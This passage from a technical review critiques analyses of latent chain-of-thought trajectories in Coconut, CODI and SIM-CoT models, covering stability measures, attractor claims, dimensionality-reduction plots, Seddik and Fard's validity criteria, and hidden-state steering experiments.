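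Duraipandian and colleagues also tested sensitivity more directly by adding noise to the input embeddings and rerunning the models, but they report results only for the SIM-CoT versions. At the two lower noise levels, the paths changed more on problems the model got wrong. Coconut's paths changed more than CODI's relative to the length of the thought vectors, which they attribute to Coconut's vectors being shorter. The test therefore provides little support for the contrast they draw between ordinary CODI and ordinary Coconut.

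### Contraction in CODI and a spike in Coconut

The main results are:

| Model | Step size | Stability values | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | roughly even | negative throughout | mostly reversing |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | falls at every step | more strongly negative | close to right angles |
| Coconut | drops between the second and third thoughts | sharp positive spike at t = 3 | reversing, except near a right angle at t = 3 |
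| Coconut with SIM-CoT | steady | flat, without the spike | reversing throughout |

Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI is a stable attractor and Coconut is an unstable, expanding system. They say SIM-CoT makes both more stable, since it removes Coconut's spike and strengthens CODI's contraction.

The spike in Coconut follows from the small step before it. Numbering the thoughts from 1, the stability value at t = 3 is the natural log of the step size from the third thought to the fourth divided by the step size from the second to the third. If the five step sizes were 10, 4, 10, 10 and 10, the stability values would be −0.92, 0.92, 0 and 0, which gives a spike with no overall expansion. Duraipandian and colleagues describe the small step as possible premature convergence and the spike as a genuine phase of exploration, but a single short step can produce the same pattern.

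Reversals can appear even when the thoughts are unrelated. If a model drew each thought at random from the same cloud of points, the cosine between consecutive steps would average about −0.5, because the path moves towards the middle thought and then away from it. Negative values are therefore evidence of an organised back-and-forth movement only if they differ clearly from this baseline.

### Expansion and exploration

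Duraipandian and colleagues take a positive stability value to mean that the model is exploring several candidate paths, and a negative value to mean that it has committed to one. They acknowledge that this link needs causal validation. They did not count the candidates in each thought or alter any of them to see how the path changed.

The measure gives the opposite result for the breadth-first search that Zhu and colleagues constructed. The thoughts in the six-node example hold one node, then three, then five. The first step has length 0.92 and the second 0.67, so the stability value is −0.31, which indicates contraction even though the number of candidates is growing. A model can also take large steps without exploring. Replacing one node with another would move its thought 1.41 units, whereas adding a second node with equal weight would move it only 0.77.

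The link between contraction and commitment is equally uncertain. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, the models' output already favoured one answer at the first thought, so a later contraction doesn't necessarily mark when a model chooses its answer. Contraction also doesn't imply compression in Liang and Pan's sense, because distances don't show how many bridge states a model represents. The amount of movement doesn't reliably indicate a thought's role either, since Aswal and colleagues found that nearly static thoughts can matter and rapidly changing ones can be unnecessary.

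### Can six thoughts show an attractor?

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that trajectories from nearby starting points approach and then stay close to. Duraipandian and colleagues describe CODI's thoughts as converging as time approaches infinity, but six thoughts give only five steps and four stability values. Shrinking steps don't guarantee convergence even on an infinite path. For example, a path with steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on never settles if they all point the same way. Researchers could test for an attractor by running more thoughts from slightly altered starting points and checking whether the paths converge. But Coconut and CODI were trained with only a few thoughts, so they might behave abnormally in much longer runs.

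Another, simpler explanation for the shrinking steps in CODI with SIM-CoT is that the model has already reached the answer. Wei and colleagues note that a model keeps producing thoughts after this point, and that these extra thoughts repeat the final prediction. Most problems in GSM8K-Aug have two to four reasoning steps, so a model with six thoughts often has some left over. If the last few thoughts encode the same answer, they are likely to be close together. If so, the shrinking should start later for longer problems, which researchers could check by grouping the problems by length.

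Small steps can also be a sign of failure, as in the collapsed Coconut run. SIM-CoT increased the distance between Coconut's thoughts in Wei and colleagues' experiment but shortened CODI's paths in Duraipandian and colleagues' analysis. These effects are compatible because they come from different methods and different numbers of thoughts, but they show that neither more nor less movement is good in itself.

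### Path length and correct answers

Duraipandian and colleagues say in their discussion that Coconut tends to be right when it does more work in latent space, while shorter and simpler paths lead to correct answers in CODI. They infer that the two methods solve problems through opposite dynamics. But in their appendix, correct answers have slightly longer paths than wrong ones for both methods, with and without SIM-CoT. These arc-length results contradict the claim about CODI and provide no evidence for opposite strategies.

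A comparison of arc lengths between the two methods would be hard to interpret because distances depend on the size of the vectors. Doubling every thought vector would double the arc length without changing the path's shape. Problem difficulty could also affect the comparison between correct and wrong answers, since harder problems may produce different paths and more mistakes for separate reasons.

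*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that the hidden states of a model trained for reasoning changed more, both over time and between layers, when its answer was correct. The difference was much weaker in a model without reasoning training, and weaker on questions that mainly test knowledge. This result points in the same direction as the one in Duraipandian and colleagues' appendix, but it is correlational and the hidden states did not come from Coconut or CODI.

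### Patterns in two-dimensional plots

Duraipandian and colleagues calculated their numerical measures from the full 768-dimensional vectors, but they also rely on two-dimensional plots. These plots discard most of the information in the vectors, and different plotting methods give conflicting pictures of the same thoughts.

For Coconut, they used dynamic mode decomposition to find a linear rule that turns each thought into the next, then plotted the path along the rule's main patterns of change. The thoughts start near the centre and spread out into a butterfly shape, and they interpret this as a sign of expanding exploration. In a t-SNE plot, which tries to keep nearby points together, the last thoughts gather in a single island, and they conclude that the model commits to a small region late in the chain. For CODI, a plot of the two directions with the most variation groups the sixth thought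 with the other late ones. UMAP, which also preserves local neighbourhoods, groups the last thoughts with the first ones.

The settings may have added to the conflict. The 8,792 problems produce 52,752 thoughts, and UMAP used only five neighbours for each, which can break a continuous cloud into separate clusters. Dynamic mode decomposition fits a linear rule to the transitions between thoughts. Six thoughts in 768 dimensions give only five transitions, which a linear rule can almost always fit exactly, so a good fit reveals little about the model. If each path was fitted with its own rule, as the reported settings imply, the signs of the plotted coordinates are arbitrary. Two similar paths could then appear on opposite sides of the plot, which might produce a butterfly or a pair of lobes.

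In another plot of Coconut, made with PHATE, the first and last thoughts are close together. Duraipandian and colleagues suggest this could reflect a shortcut between early and late representations. But two vectors can be similar even if no information passes directly between them, so only an intervention could show that the model bypasses the thoughts in between.

In the plots, the average paths for right and wrong answers nearly coincide, and the main directions of variation mostly reflect a thought's position in the sequence. The numerical measures also have similar profiles across seven categories of problem, from geometry to money. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that the dynamics mainly reflect the model rather than the type of problem. If so, we can learn little from the average path about how the model solves any particular problem.

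### Criteria for a valid latent thought

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, start from what a latent thought is supposed to do. In a valid system, replacing written reasoning with a thought leaves the probabilities of the subsequent text unchanged. Two inputs share a thought exactly when they lead to the same distribution of outputs, and the same applies to completed answers and their meanings. Seddik and Fard prove that, for a finite set of inputs, this is equivalent to the strongest form of four properties:

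- Causality means that the thought can replace the written reasoning without changing what follows.
- Minimality means that the thought keeps only the information about the input that the output needs.
- Separability means that outputs with different meanings have distinguishable thoughts.
- Stability means that the thought reflects the range of possible answers and does not depend on their wording.

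Seddik and Fard tested these properties with approximate measures. CODI and SIM-CoT met every criterion except minimality. Coconut's feedback mechanism failed all four, but the researchers tested it only in models that had not been trained with Coconut.

The measure of causality is based on how far the probabilities of the answer's tokens are from those after written reasoning. It is scaled so that written reasoning scores 100% and omitting the thoughts scores 0%. The table shows each replacement's score and the models' accuracy.

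| Percentage | CODI, GPT-2 | SIM-CoT, GPT-2 | CODI, Llama | SIM-CoT, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 83.8 | 76.5 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Thoughts from another question | 55.5 | 38.6 | 39.9 | 45.8 |
| Random vectors | 16.3 | 10.1 | 64.2 | 74.1 |
| Problems solved | 42.5 | 39.3 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

In both Llama models, random vectors recover most of the reasoning by this measure, perhaps because they restore the expected format. Thoughts from another question do worse than random vectors, which suggests that their content misleads the models. With GPT-2, SIM-CoT recovers less of the reasoning than CODI and solves fewer problems. The smoother paths that Duraipandian and colleagues found with SIM-CoT therefore don't imply that a thought is a better substitute for written reasoning.

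Compression can also mean minimality, which concerns how much information about the input a thought retains. Seddik and Fard asked each model to state the answer from its thoughts, and then to restate the question from the thoughts and the answer. CODI and SIM-CoT recovered little of the answer and scored exactly zero on the question. But the scoring rule sets the question score to zero whenever a model gains little from seeing the question. Random vectors also scored exactly zero in these models, as expected under this rule. The zeros may therefore mean that the models cannot follow the instruction to restate a question, so they aren't good evidence about what the thoughts contain.

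Seddik and Fard use "stability" in a sense unrelated to step sizes. They sampled eight answers to each question and tested whether the thoughts could be used to predict if those answers differ in meaning. CODI scored about 79% with both base models, where chance is 50%, compared with 62% and 56% for an embedding of the question alone. They connect this property with superposition, but a thought that encoded only the difficulty of the problem, without holding several lines of reasoning, could also predict whether the answers would vary.

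### Changing the path

An experimenter has to change a movement to learn whether it contributes to reasoning. Chang and colleagues linked a direction of movement to the output by rotating early thoughts, but they did not link it to a particular intermediate result.

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) introduces a method called PAIR that changes the path while a model generates text. It divides the reasoning into phases and learns a direction for each one that is associated with the quality of the reasoning path. During generation, it changes the hidden state at a chosen layer:

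new state = old state + strength × direction for the current phase

The steering strength depends on how the current state scores for that phase, and the method caps it to avoid very large changes. The experimenter can steer a single phase or switch directions as the solution progresses. Steering changes the path instead of only measuring it, but the directions represent general quality rather than known values such as the bridge states in Liang and Pan's task.

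Liang and Pan's task would allow a more specific test. For the list 6, 9, 4, the bridge state is 5. An experimenter could shift an early thought along the direction that separates 5 from 11, then check whether the later thoughts move as they do in problems with a bridge state of 11 and whether the answer changes from 21 to 45. As a control, the experimenter could make a shift of the same size in an unrelated direction.
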